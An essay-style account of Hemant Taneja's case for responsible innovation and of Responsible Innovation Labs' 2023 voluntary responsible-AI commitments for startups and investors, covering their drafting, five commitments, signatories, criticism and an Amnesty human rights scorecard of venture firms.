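# Hemant Taneja and voluntary responsible-AI commitments for startups and investors

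## Taneja's career and his case for responsible innovation

Hemant Taneja is an Indian-born American investor who has run the venture capital firm General Catalyst since 2021. He also co-founded Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit coalition of founders and investors. In November 2023 RIL published voluntary responsible-AI commitments for startups and the firms that fund them. The commitments grew out of an argument Taneja had developed over several years in books, essays and talks that young technology companies should, before they grow, look for the harm they might do, and that those that do so will also make their investors the most money.

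A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies, usually for a minority stake in each. The money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, and the firm keeps a share of any profit. Most of the companies in a fund return little, and a few very large successes have to make up for the rest, which is why venture investors press for growth. Early investors have more influence than a minority stake suggests, because the company has few staff and often no settled way of making money. They may join its board, help it hire and introduce it to the next round of investors. In *Build, Don't Break*, a talk at Stanford University, Taneja (2021) described the work as helping founders with their key decisions, but thought the founder must have the last word. Jon Zieger, the lawyer who founded RIL with Taneja, explained at Stanford a few months later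 why the chance to shape a company is temporary. In *What is Responsible Innovation?*, Zieger (2021) said that founders choose a company's incentives at first, but the company then builds itself around those incentives and makes promises to investors based on them, and from then on the founders' decisions follow from those incentives.

### Career

Taneja grew up in a low-income household in Delhi and moved to Boston as a teenager. His father, who had gone ahead to find work, lost his job days after the rest of the family arrived. In an interview that Luna (2024) published for Stanford's business school, Taneja named learning and risk-taking as the things that shaped him. He earned five degrees at MIT, in subjects from computer science to biology, then left a doctoral programme in 1999 to start a mobile technology company with friends. By his own account he was terrible at it. The founders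 sold the company after about four years. Taneja then joined General Catalyst, which Joel Cutler and David Fialkow had started in 2000, as an entrepreneur in residence. People in that role work from an investor's office while looking for a company to start, but Taneja became an investor instead.

His early investments included the payments company Stripe, the messaging company Snap and the payroll company Gusto. He also helped to start companies, mostly in health care. He and Glen Tullman founded Livongo, which monitors people with diabetes remotely. Livongo merged with the telemedicine company Teladoc in 2020 in a deal worth $18.5 billion. Commure, a health software company he also helped to start, later merged with Athelas. By the end of 2024 General Catalyst managed more than $43 billion. It holds stakes in the AI developers Anthropic and Mistral and in the defence companies Anduril and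 Helsing, so Taneja has a large financial interest in the industry whose conduct he wants to improve.

### From rented scale to responsible innovation

*Unscaled* (Taneja and Maney, 2018) tries to explain why small companies had begun to beat large ones, and discusses responsibility only marginally. For most of the twentieth century, a manufacturer had to build its own factories, distribution and marketing. The cost kept rivals out and could be recovered only through mass sales. *The End of Scale*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article adapted from the book, dates the change to about 2007, when smartphones, social networks and cloud computing took off together. Startups could now rent computing power and access to customers. The other half of Taneja and Maney's argument is that AI software, by learning about individuals, lets a small firm fit its product to a narrow market at a profit. Taneja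 calls this "economies of unscale".

Radio is one of the book's examples. Station owners used to make money by attracting the broadest possible audience. Until 1996 American law limited each company to forty stations; after Congress removed the limit, the largest owner built up more than twelve hundred and standardised their playlists. Around 2002 Bill Moore, an entrepreneur in Texas, had the idea of a digital recorder for radio, found that nobody could search radio programmes online, and hired contractors around the world to enter the listings. The product failed with consumers. After the iPhone and fast mobile networks arrived, Moore's company, now called TuneIn, turned the listings into an app that had 60 million users by 2016. As Taneja and Maney tell it, a small station can now rely on TuneIn to reach listeners anywhere in the world without owning anything on a global scale. TuneIn's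 software tracks what each user plays and where, and recommends the station to the people most likely to enjoy it.

One reader of the MIT Sloan Management Review article objected that size still mattered because AI itself needs large amounts of data. Taneja has since moved some way towards that view. In 2024 he said that startups were losing their advantage in core software because the big technology companies had data, money and computing power and had learned to move fast. He gave the example of Microsoft, which had taken the largest share of the new market for AI that writes code.

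*Unscaled* also contains an early form of the later argument. Taneja and Maney conceded that the same forces that helped small media companies had damaged journalism and fed political echo chambers. They then blamed policymakers for failing to think through the consequences. In 2019 Taneja turned to founders and investors instead, in a *Harvard Business Review* essay called "The Era of 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Over". The title refers to an early Facebook motto, which reflected the habit of releasing a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, and correcting it as customers react. Taneja objected that this approach suits games but not medicine or teaching, where it means experimenting with people's health or education.

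He proposed the "minimum virtuous product" in its place. Boyden's *From Disruption to Elevation* quotes the essay's standard that companies should "test for the effect on stakeholders and build in guards against potential harms". On his podcast, in All Turtles' *The Minimum Virtuous Product*, Taneja applied it to Airbnb, Uber and Facebook, saying that even if their founders meant well, they could have used data and AI to measure their products' effects on people. The essay also lists eight questions investors should ask founders. The first is what change in society the founder hopes to bring about, and another concerns diversity. Taneja later sorted the eight under two headings, mindset and mechanisms. Mindset covers whether everyone involved, including investors, has thought about second- and third-order effects. His example of a mechanism is the "algorithmic canary", a measurement that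 gives early warning of a product's side effects on society, much as canaries once warned miners of gas.

Those two headings became the framework of his next book, Taneja's *Intended Consequences* (2022), a playbook for founders and investors. 3D InCites' *Two Pillars* (2022), an extract from the book, outlines them. The mindset is to "plan to endure", since a founder who expects to run the company for decades has reason to ask how things might go wrong. The mechanism is a business model that rewards good consequences, plus "key consequence indicators" that managers use to check whether they are on course. Taneja thinks earlier movements such as stakeholder capitalism and corporate social responsibility lacked mechanisms, because they relied on good intentions and left incentives unchanged.

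By 2024 he had built a version of this into General Catalyst. He told Luna's Stanford audience that a head of responsible innovation reviews every company before the firm invests, looking at the founders' mindset and the mechanisms in the business. But he was talking less about preventing harm and more about transforming whole industries, about "radical collaboration" with the hospitals and governments that already run them, and about helping democratic nations secure their own supplies of energy, semiconductors and weapons. In an author's biography, Taneja describes his aim for the firm as supporting "global resilience through applied AI". His book titles reflect the change in emphasis. *Intended Consequences* had "responsible innovation" in its subtitle, while his 2025 book is called *Transformation Principles: How to Create Enduring Change*, although the idea of endurance carries over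 from the earlier book.

### Responsibility and returns

These texts share a financial argument for responsible innovation. In 2021 Taneja called the choice between impact and returns a "false choice", and in 2024 he said the firm reviews its deals for responsibility partly because it expects this to raise returns.

Taneja's case for responsible innovation rests on financial self-interest rather than altruism. Twenty years ago, he argues, startups sold software to hospitals and schools and competed for perhaps 1 percent of their customers' budgets. Now they provide the health care and schooling themselves and compete for the whole budget. Markets that large have room for many winners, so being first helps a company less than it would have helped a search engine. Regulators also watch these markets closely. A product can reach hundreds of millions of people in a couple of years, so a harm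 nobody looked for can become a crisis before the company has time to change, and by then its business model is fixed. Venture returns depend on the few companies that keep growing for a very long time, so investors should worry from the start about anything that might cut that growth short. Harm to customers or the public is one of the main risks.

In *The Era of Blitzscaling Is Over*, Taneja (2022) bases his case mainly on a comparison of two companies that sold payroll and benefits software to small businesses. Zenefits gave its software away and earned commissions when customers bought health insurance through it. Its annual recurring revenue went from $1 million to $20 million between 2014 and 2015, and investors valued it at $4.5 billion. To keep growing that fast, the company had to push insurance on customers who might not want it, and it let brokers sell in states where they had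 no licence. Fines came to nearly $9 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought charges of misleading investors. The chief executive resigned in early 2016, the valuation halved, and almost half the staff lost their jobs.

Gusto charged a subscription, so it grew more slowly, but customers who got nothing from the service would cancel. Its chief executive, Josh Reeves, set the pace of growth by watching how customers fared, how employees felt, and what it cost to win and serve each customer. He took bad results as a reason to slow down and very good ones as a sign that the company was being too cautious. In 2020 investors valued Gusto at $4 billion.

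The comparison of Gusto and Zenefits supports a narrower claim than Taneja's. General Catalyst owns a stake in Gusto, so he is not a neutral observer, and one pair of companies cannot show how responsible companies do on average. More importantly, Zenefits fell because it broke insurance rules and regulators penalized it. A company whose harm is legal, or falls on people who are neither its customers nor its staff, may never face such penalties. Gusto's three measures would also miss that kind of harm, because they cover only customers, employees and the company's own finances. Taneja's examples of companies that the public turned against, Airbnb, Uber and Facebook, raise the same problem, because all three are still very large public companies.

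Livongo is stronger evidence for his case. Its founders estimated that American health care for people with diabetes and related conditions costs about $350 billion a year, and they set out to cut $100 billion of that by keeping patients well. They sold first to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, because those employers benefit when workers stay healthy. Keeping patients well was therefore also good for business, and the company went public within six years. However, the price Teladoc agreed to pay in the merger does not measure how much the health system saved.

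Livongo's founders had to search for customers whose interests already matched those of the patients. Without such customers, a company's business model may conflict with its intentions. Taneja writes, in the extract that 3D InCites published, that such a company will eventually have to choose between them, and that "financial results almost always trump good intentions". This is a large concession, because it limits his thesis to companies designed to make responsibility profitable. He calls advertising a misaligned business model because the people who pay are not the people who benefit. His remedy is to choose another model early on, which works only if the founders and their investors are willing to give up the first one.

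Before settling on RIL's programme, Zieger and his colleagues held about a hundred conversations with founders. A number of those running early-stage companies told him that they cared a great deal about responsibility but had little time for it because they did not see it as a way to grow faster. Taneja could fairly reply that investors should step in because a founder who is months from running out of money is badly placed to judge what pays over twenty years.

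Investors face pressures of their own, however. Taneja told Luna's audience that a firm has to deliver great returns before its limited partners will let it try anything new. Some of his colleagues feared that the reviews would be bureaucratic, or would put off the most ambitious founders, who might think General Catalyst was more interested in charity than returns. He addressed this partly by changing the firm's vocabulary, so it does not use the phrase "responsible innovation" with its health care founders. When the partners considered investing in Anduril, they met several times in a week, wrote an ethics memo and went ahead. The debate seems to have been serious, but a profitable deal that the firm had turned down would be stronger evidence that it will give up profit for its principles.

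The results are also hard for an outsider to check. Taneja rejects the environmental, social and governance (ESG) checklists that many large investors use because, he says, Tesla routinely fails them despite moving an industry towards electric cars, and a new company has no data to put in them. He prefers to judge inputs, meaning the founders' mindset and the mechanisms they have planned. That is sensible for a company with five employees, but it leaves the judgment to an investor who may badly want the deal. His interviewer, Shantam Jain, mentioned one possible outside check, which is that the SEC could fine General Catalyst for failing to follow the criteria it announced.

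Catherine Bracy's critique of venture capital, *World Eaters* (2025), starts from a similar complaint about putting growth above all else. Kirkus Reviews (2024) quotes her call for venture capitalists to focus on breakthroughs "rather than the pursuit of windfalls". Taneja thinks a patient investor can have both, while Bracy asks investors to put breakthroughs first. It is hard to say from Zenefits and Gusto alone that she is wrong to think they must.

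### The founding of Responsible Innovation Labs

RIL began as an attempt to supply the mechanisms. Zieger left his post as Stripe's general counsel at the beginning of 2020 and started talking with former colleagues about what the technology industry had broken. The best date for RIL's founding is 2021. When Zieger spoke at Stanford that September, it already had a team, a class of summer interns and a first project under way, and his host described it as being in its first year. Some accounts date the organisation to 2023, the year of its AI commitments, and InfluenceWatch gives June 2022, the month of its charter, but both dates are too late. Responsible Innovation Labs (2022) names three co-founders in its announcement of the charter: Taneja, who chaired it; Zieger, who ran it; and Diede van Lamoen, formerly Stripe's head of international business.

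The founders first planned to reach companies at the earliest stage, when their habits are easiest to change. After the interviews, they dropped that plan, at least for a while, and Zieger turned to companies two or three years from a stock market listing, which had staff to spare for responsible innovation and expected investors to ask about it. He also hoped that limited partners would force venture firms to act, but this proved "not to be super fruitful". He still wanted venture firms to adopt RIL's standards as a condition of investment. Zieger believed that most companies would welcome clear, detailed laws but expected legislators to produce vague ones, and he concluded that the core of the work would have to come from industry.

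RIL's advisory board ratified the charter in June 2022. General Catalyst (2022) welcomed it, defining responsible innovation as a framework for building companies "engineered - from the outset - for exceptional financial and societal returns", and listed 40 members. They included rival venture firms such as Khosla Ventures and Bessemer Venture Partners, and the managers of the Oxford and Princeton university endowments. Membership was broad, but eight of the 15 advisers had ties to General Catalyst. Three held positions at the firm, and five, including Reeves of Gusto and Tullman, led companies that it had backed or helped to create.

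The charter has five pillars. RIL listed its values in a tax filing, the text of which appears in Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*:

- shared prosperity
- sustainability
- respecting people
- societal responsibility
- championing inclusion

A year earlier Zieger had worked with four pillars: privacy and safety, diversity, economic opportunity, and the environment. Societal responsibility appears to be the one added later. None of the five is specific to AI, and the headings alone are too general for anyone to breach. Working groups of members, one for each pillar, were to write detailed standards for publication in the last quarter of 2022. RIL describes a narrower project in the same tax filing, a set of responsible AI standards for startups, due in the last quarter of 2023.

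## What the 2023 commitments ask of startups and investors

RIL published its AI standards on 14 November 2023 as two documents. The "Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors" are a short five-part pledge, and the Responsible AI Protocol is a 15-page guide to carrying them out. Unlike the previous year's charter, the pledge covers only AI, and it gives investors their own role in the startups they fund. It is not legally binding, and signatories enforce it themselves.

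### Drafting and launch

Work on the text began in April 2023, and a core group of 20 people met weekly that summer. Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) lists them in its *Overview* of the project. Three, including Taneja, worked at General Catalyst, and three more ran or advised RIL. The group also included a policy analyst from Anthropic, Meta's chief ethicist and Salesforce's chief ethical and human use officer. Most of the rest came from younger technology companies such as Hive, Credo AI and Grammarly. The list includes nobody from a consumer, labour or human rights group, although RIL said the core group reviewed comments from a wider coalition that included members of civil society.

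By the summer RIL had settled on the protocol's five parts, and their wording changed only slightly in the final text. RIL planned to publish the protocol in September and described it as both a decision guide and an "accountability mechanism". On 3 October Taneja presented the project at a Fortune conference. Confino (2023) reported in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* that signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and commit to improvements. The November version was milder, since companies were to test their own products and decide what to disclose. Either RIL softened the draft in the intervening six weeks or Confino's summary made it sound stricter than it was.

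Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, came to San Francisco for the launch. She appeared briefly before the press and then met privately with investors and founders, according to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. Raimondo presented the pledge as an extension of the promises the White House had obtained from companies such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and said that commitments were needed "throughout the ecosystem". Some investors attacked the pledge on X.

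### The Commerce Department's role

Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* quotes a senior official as saying that Commerce had "provided feedback to Responsible Innovation Labs regarding our Department's priorities". Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, said RIL had spoken with Biden administration officials several times before it published the pledge. Raimondo then appeared at the launch and praised the pledge as leadership "from the private sector". These actions don't amount to writing the pledge, signing it or agreeing to enforce it.

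Several reporters made the department's role sound larger than the department did. Confino called the project a "joint effort" and wrote that the government would enter into a voluntary agreement with venture firms, though the same article quotes the department's more modest account. Axios called it a "partnership" at the launch. The department's account is more reliable, because the department had little reason to play down a project its secretary was about to promote in person.

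A startup that followed a federal agency's standard might expect some goodwill from regulators later, but comments on a private group's draft give founders no such assurance. At least one signatory wanted something close to it. In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*, Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital compared investors to Henry Ford, who would have wanted to know that cars could use public roads before building factories. The people behind the pledge disagreed on whether it would prepare the way for law or make law less necessary. Farshchi expected the group's work to lead to regulation, and the Commerce official had called such commitments a "bridge to regulation". Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners stressed in the Venture Daily article that the pledge was not regulation, and Axios reported that it was partly an attempt to head off rules from above.

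### The five commitments

The headings are very general. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* lists them in full. The protocol turns them into advice that a small company could act on. Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, written for the business magazine Inc., goes through that advice with comments from Bansal.

The first commitment, to "secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI", covers internal rules for the use of AI, along with privacy and security. RIL advises startups to hold a regular meeting, called a "Responsible AI Key Stakeholder Forum", where people from every part of the business discuss how to use the technology. Bansal's reason is that risks grow when departments do not talk to each other. In a company of five, the forum would include everyone and be easy to hold, but nobody there is likely to overrule the founder. RIL also suggests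 ways to involve people from outside the company, which would help more with that problem.

The next commitment is to "foster trust through transparency". RIL suggests that a company consider publishing a statement of values that explains how it intends to use AI, what could go wrong and what it is doing about it. It also suggests a model card for each new version of a model, a short public document that describes what the model is for and which safety tests the developer ran. Adams, RIL's interim director during the drafting, describes this commitment in *A better way to build* as including the disclosure of "appropriate information", and the company decides what is appropriate. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, an earlier pledge for leading AI developers, are firmer. Signatories undertook to publish a report on every significant new model within the pledge's scope, including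 the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

The third commitment, to "forecast AI risks & benefits", comes closest to the mindset Taneja asks of founders. Before building a product, the company assesses how reliable and secure the model is, what data it learned from, whether it is biased and whether it fits the company's values. Adams adds that the company should use the results to shape the product. Bansal told Sherry that stock market investors and regulators will eventually want the same information, and that collecting it early is much easier than reconstructing it.

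The fourth commitment, which applies once the product exists, is to "audit and test to ensure product safety". RIL recommends watching the system for errors, keeping a human involved when AI helps make decisions, and limiting unplanned uses. Adams also mentions checking outputs for discrimination and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The startup can do all of this auditing itself, whereas in accounting an outside firm examines the books.

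The last commitment is to "make regular and ongoing improvements". In practice, the company repeats the earlier steps by collecting feedback, forecasting again when its plans change, continuing to test, and telling the people affected what it has changed. RIL's advice on this commitment is the least specific of the five, perhaps because a startup's product may change completely within a year.

Outsiders such as customers can see whether a company has published a statement of values or a model card, but they can see evidence of the meetings, forecasts and tests only if the company chooses to publish it.

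### What investors undertake

Investors who sign promise to make reasonable efforts to foster responsible practice among the companies they have funded and to encourage those companies to make the same commitments. They also promise to make reasonable efforts to consult the commitments during due diligence, the checks they make on a company before investing.

None of these verbs requires a result. An investor can encourage a founder who refuses, or consult the commitments and then ignore them. Some of this restraint is reasonable because, as Axios noted, a venture firm does not usually control the companies it invests in, so it could not honestly promise that they would all comply. But a firm fully controls its own investment decisions, and even there it promises only to consult the commitments.

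In practice, consulting varies by firm. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicted that signatories would look for clear forecasts, detailed testing plans, evidence of internal governance and red teaming. That goes well beyond what the investors promised. PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, heard from venture managers that some had set questions and areas of risk to assess, while others knew about AI ethics but might not apply it systematically. PRI also noted that a product could harm people without threatening the investor's returns, and the promise to consult does not settle what a firm should do in that case.

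Radical Ventures, a signatory that invests only in AI, takes a more thorough approach. Morris and Rosenberg's *Underwriting Responsible AI* describes a risk register that the firm uses in its own due diligence and has made public. The register covers social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk. The investor scores each threat by its likelihood and severity, and the register offers ways to reduce it. The firm can then make sure that the startup raises enough money to pay for the remedy. Morris and Rosenberg present the register as a guide to the investment committee's discussion and not as a checklist, so a high score does not block a deal. It also differs from the human rights due diligence that Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) looked for at twelve venture firms and accelerators.

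### An illustration: one startup from first meeting to funding

Tessel, a company invented for this example, has six employees and sells software that ranks job applicants for small employers. The software runs on a language model that Tessel rents from a larger company. A venture firm that has signed the commitments is considering investing $3 million in Tessel.

At the first meeting, a partner at the firm may ask how Tessel tests its rankings and may mention the commitments. The text doesn't require the partner to do either, because the promise to encourage companies applies only to those in the firm's portfolio, and Tessel is not one of them yet.

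The firm has promised to make a reasonable effort to consult the commitments during due diligence. Suppose an associate filling in a risk register notices that the software seems to rank older applicants lower. The firm could pay for a proper test of bias, or ask Tessel to fix the fault first. But the commitments don't require a test or set a level of bias at which the firm should walk away, so the firm would keep its promise even if the investment committee read the associate's note and approved the deal that afternoon.

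When the lawyers draw up the contract, the firm could make signing the commitments a condition of the investment, much as Zieger had once hoped venture firms would do with RIL's standards, but again the text does not require this. Once the money arrives, Tessel is a portfolio company, and the firm should encourage it to sign. An email might be enough, and Tessel can refuse.

If Tessel signs the five commitments, its founders may well act on them, perhaps by holding the monthly meeting, testing the rankings and correcting them. But if they drop the meeting in a bad quarter, they do not have to tell RIL or the investor. The older applicants, who are neither Tessel's customers nor its staff, would learn about the bias only if Tessel decided to publish it.

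### Who signed

Reports of the launch give different numbers of signatories. *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*, a Bloomberg story carried by InvestmentNews, counted 35 venture capital firms. Axios reported 35 investors, and Government Technology reported 35 "companies and investor groups". PYMNTS and Venture Daily reported more than 40 venture firms. Taneja, announcing the launch, counted more than 35 venture firms and more than 15 other companies, or at least 50 signatories in all.

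Writers disagree on the number of signatories largely because they counted different groups. The signatories included venture firms such as Lux Capital and Mayfield, AI companies such as Inflection AI and Credo AI, and the Ford Foundation. Counting only investors gives about 35, while counting every signatory gives more than 50. The figure of just over 40 venture firms matches neither count, and may include late signatures or a few names that were not venture firms.

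By 15 February 2024, according to Lowenstein Sandler, the total had passed 100. The law firm was counting venture funds "and others in the technology industry", so its figure does not show that the number of venture firms had tripled in three months. The tax filing that Impala reproduces refers to nearly 100 member firms and advisers, but this is not a count of AI pledge signatories. It includes anyone who had joined in support of the charter or any of RIL's commitments, and RIL wrote it before the AI pledge was launched.

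### The case for a pledge aimed at startups

Lauren Wagner, an adviser to RIL who sat in the core group, told Confino that big companies have whole teams for responsible AI and for trust and safety, some with PhDs in the subject, but "early-stage companies don't have that". A founder can read 15 pages in an afternoon but would probably not read a framework written for a compliance department. A legal duty to buy outside audits could cost a six-person company more than it can afford, while its largest rivals would barely notice the expense. According to a person close to the project, RIL chose startups partly so that future AI rules would not favour the biggest companies.

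The second reason is timing. Zieger argued that early incentives stick, and Bansal added, in comments to Axios, that it is more efficient to build responsibility in at the start. For example, a startup that doesn't record where its data came from when it trains its first model may have to retrain the model if a customer asks about the data three years later. The commitments also reach early-stage founders, who had told RIL they were too busy, through investors, and founders usually make time for the people who decide whether to fund them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Venture Capital Crucial to Push for ‘Ethical’ AI and Tech Standards* argues more generally that venture investors are well placed to press for responsible technology because they act as mentors as well as funders.

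RIL's supporters also believe customers will reward companies that take part. Bansal told Sherry that large businesses buying AI products will care about transparency, and Farshchi of Lux Capital said people will adopt AI widely only if they feel comfortable with it. Investors increasingly share this view. Project Liberty's *Pioneering VC Survey*, published in 2026 by an institute that campaigns for responsible technology, found that nine in ten venture investors saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI. The survey measures what investors expect, though, not what customers pay for. The argument is strongest for a product like hospital software, whose buyer would suffer if it failed. It is weaker for Tessel, because an employer may never notice the good applicants it did not interview.

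The pledge set out to fill a real gap. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful than the best one the signing company has already made. Many startups build their products on another company's model instead of making such a model themselves, so those clauses would not apply to them even if they signed. The mandatory evaluations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also applied only to developers of the most powerful models. Yet a small company can do serious harm by using another company's model to choose tenants or sort patients. RIL's commitments cover such a company, and its investors may be the only outsiders who see the product before the public does.

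A common standard could also spare founders from answering a different questionnaire for every investor, and make it harder for them to avoid the questions by going to a firm that asks fewer. The second benefit depends on how many investors sign, because founders can still take money from firms that haven't. Lowenstein Sandler thought signatories might push the rest of the market to adopt similar rules.

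## Objections from both sides and the evidence on compliance

Many founders and investors disliked the pledge because its signatories might lead the rest of the market to follow. Government Technology reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement on X with the words "Absolutely not". His reasons are clearer in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay he had published a month earlier, which describes a sixty-year campaign against technology under names such as "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Other critics had the opposite complaint, that the pledge did not oblige anyone to do anything.

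### The case against any pledge

Andreessen shares his view with supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few restraints, and accuse more cautious people of denying humanity the benefits. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* treats the dispute over the pledge as part of a wider split between this camp and investors who want safeguards. A few weeks after the launch, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would start donating to members of Congress who shared its views on technology.

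Founders could make the more direct threat of raising money elsewhere. PYMNTS reported that some people in the field had pulled out of meetings with venture firms, arguing that statements like this one endangered open-source AI research and helped large companies shape regulation in their favour. The chief executive of a blockchain company thanked RIL for a "very helpful list to not accept money from".

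The serious argument behind the jokes was that a founder with six employees and eight months of money would have to spend time on forums, forecasts and model cards that a rival could skip. Many critics also thought that venture capitalists were poorly equipped to audit AI models and that the text dwelt on risks to investors. Analytics India Magazine's *Why are VCs Getting Generative AI Wrong?* suggested that venture capitalists were as new to generative AI as consumers were.

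The greater harm would come later, if legislators who wanted to regulate startups turned the pledge, which dozens of investors had already endorsed, into law. The burden would fall hardest on small companies. On "AI Discourse Deranged", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, co-host Erik Torenberg described the fear that the pledge was a "Trojan horse" for a body with the legal power to decide who may innovate. Critics had some grounds for suspicion, since some of the pledge's supporters expected it to lead to regulation and its core group included staff from Meta and Salesforce.

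Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.AI, objected to the fourth commitment, to "audit and test to ensure product safety". He thought it "literally impossible" to ensure that a general-purpose model is safe, and expected that trying would make models less safe. The same model can draft a love letter or a fraudulent invoice, so its maker cannot test every use. This is a good objection to the word "ensure", but it applies less to RIL's more modest advice to watch for errors and limit unplanned uses. Many startups also sell a product with a narrow purpose, which they can test. The newsletter Ben's Bites dismissed the talk of blacklists as drama and called the signatories respected firms, but it too complained of vague definitions and a limiting approach to testing.

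### Replies from Taneja and the signatories

Taneja answered on 15 November, the day after the launch. He agreed with the critics that open source mattered for competition and security and that governments could easily regulate too much, as he thought some European proposals did. He also promised "better feedback cycles" so that officials would hear from founders at every stage, not only from companies with large budgets and Washington offices. But he kept the pledge because he regarded a company's internal governance as different from regulation. Adams listed the same five commitments in 2024, so the criticism does not seem to have changed them.

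Signatories described the pledge in equally mild terms. Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners said it brought an additional "level of hygiene" to managing investments, according to InvestmentNews. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital told Venture Daily that it was a collaboration in which no single firm dictated the guidelines. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Taneja called the pledge one way for companies to think about regulation without jumping to it.

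Torenberg's co-host, Nathan Labenz, reversed the Trojan horse argument. He thought attacks on people trying to establish good practice would bring on heavy-handed rules, because an industry that wants to avoid regulation has to show it has its problems under control. Both he and Torenberg were predicting how legislators would behave, and the pledge is weak evidence for either prediction. They also discussed product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, as another way to meet the concerns. Relying on it would spare careful founders some paperwork, but people can sue only if they know what harmed them, and the older applicants in the Tessel example would not know.

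There is no public report of any signatory withdrawing, although one or two could have left unannounced while the total rose. The founders' boycott is just as hard to trace, because PYMNTS did not name the people who cancelled meetings and no signatory has said publicly that it lost a deal over the pledge. The criticism does not seem to have put off limited partners. General Catalyst had $25 billion in assets when The Information reported that Taneja's strategy had attracted "a loud chorus of jeers from his VC peers", and it managed more than $43 billion by the end of 2024.

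Axios suggested discounting some of the rhetoric because everyone in the quarrel was a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists state their values partly to market their firms. Andreessen's post would have appealed to founders who dislike oversight, and signing the commitments would have appealed to founders who welcome it.

### The human rights study

In a December 2023 study, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' effects on human rights, gave two signatories some credit for the pledge and did not attack it directly. But they judged venture firms by a more demanding standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should find out how its business might harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, and account for what it has done. The two groups also wanted governments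 to require investors to make such checks.

The researchers chose the ten largest venture firms with at least one investment in generative AI, plus two accelerators, which offer new startups training, mentoring and money. They relied on public documents to answer eight questions about each firm, two each on its public commitment, formal policy, due diligence and support for portfolio companies. One question in each pair concerned responsible technology or investment in general, and the other concerned human rights by name. An activity already in place earned 2 points, one partly in place or under way earned 1, and a lack of evidence earned 0. The researchers wrote to all 12 firms in May 2023 and again on 9 November, and none replied.

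| Firm | Commitment (of 4) | Policy (of 4) | Due diligence (of 4) | Portfolio support (of 4) | Total (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techstars | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Insight Partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| General Catalyst | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Each of the other nine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine firms that scored 0 included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and the accelerator Y Combinator, which had 37 generative AI investments, more than any other firm in the study. Bessemer Venture Partners also scored 0, although it had been a member of RIL since at least 2022.

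Two of General Catalyst's six points clearly depend on RIL. The firm earned one for policy by signing the commitments and one for portfolio support by working with RIL, although it had given no details of that work. Its website earned it three more, two for a page on responsible innovation and one for principles such as privacy and diversity, which the researchers counted as a partial commitment to human rights.

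The last point, for due diligence, is odd because the scorecard's explanation is that General Catalyst "has not disclosed any information" about whether it makes such checks. Elsewhere Amnesty International describes the firm as putting in place a process to look for risks such as bias, but the nearby notes cite only Insight's policy and the RIL commitments. If the point came from the pledge, half of General Catalyst's score depends on RIL, but if it was a mistake, the firm should have scored 5. A mistake is quite possible, since the same scorecard lists 1 point out of 4 as 0 percent.

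The scores measure what firms publish, which may differ from what they do. Taneja said in 2024 that General Catalyst reviews every company for responsible innovation before investing, and in testimony in 2025 the firm said it checks AI companies for ethical risks. If those checks already existed in 2023, the firm could have raised its score by describing them on its website. Techstars earned most of its points for a written policy, and the researchers gave no example of a company it had turned down. The study also came out only weeks after the pledge, so General Catalyst received its point for signing before it had much time to keep or break its promise.

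The firms were asked by letter whether they had ever declined an investment or sold a stake because of human rights risks. One documented refusal would be better evidence of a firm's practice than its score.

In 2021 Amnesty International surveyed 53 firms and accelerators. It found one whose human rights checks might meet the UN standard, and no evidence of any such checks at 44 others. Amnesty concluded in 2023 that little had changed. The later sample is too small and too different for an exact comparison, but it is hard to see progress in nine scores of zero.

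### Leverage and cost

Amnesty and its partner hold that even a minority investor has a responsibility to use its influence over a company. They call for four measures, none of which RIL's signatories promised. They want investors to put a commitment to human rights in the term sheet, which sets out the main terms of a deal, and to require yearly public reports. They also want outside audits of systems that carry a significant risk of abuse, and they expect investors to sell their stakes if a serious risk cannot be reduced.

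Investors have more bargaining power to require responsible-AI commitments before a deal closes, when they can refuse to invest and many startups have no other offer. Afterward they have fewer options, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The term sheet is therefore the most realistic place for a firm condition.

But a founder with several offers could avoid such a condition by choosing another investor, as the critics on X threatened to do. This is a good argument for Amnesty's preference for law, and for its proposal that limited partners should fund only venture firms with human rights policies. Zieger had little success with limited partners in 2021, but their interest seems to have grown. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reported that American limited partners were asking venture firms direct questions about AI risk. In a survey published in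 2026, about half of the venture capitalists expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund.

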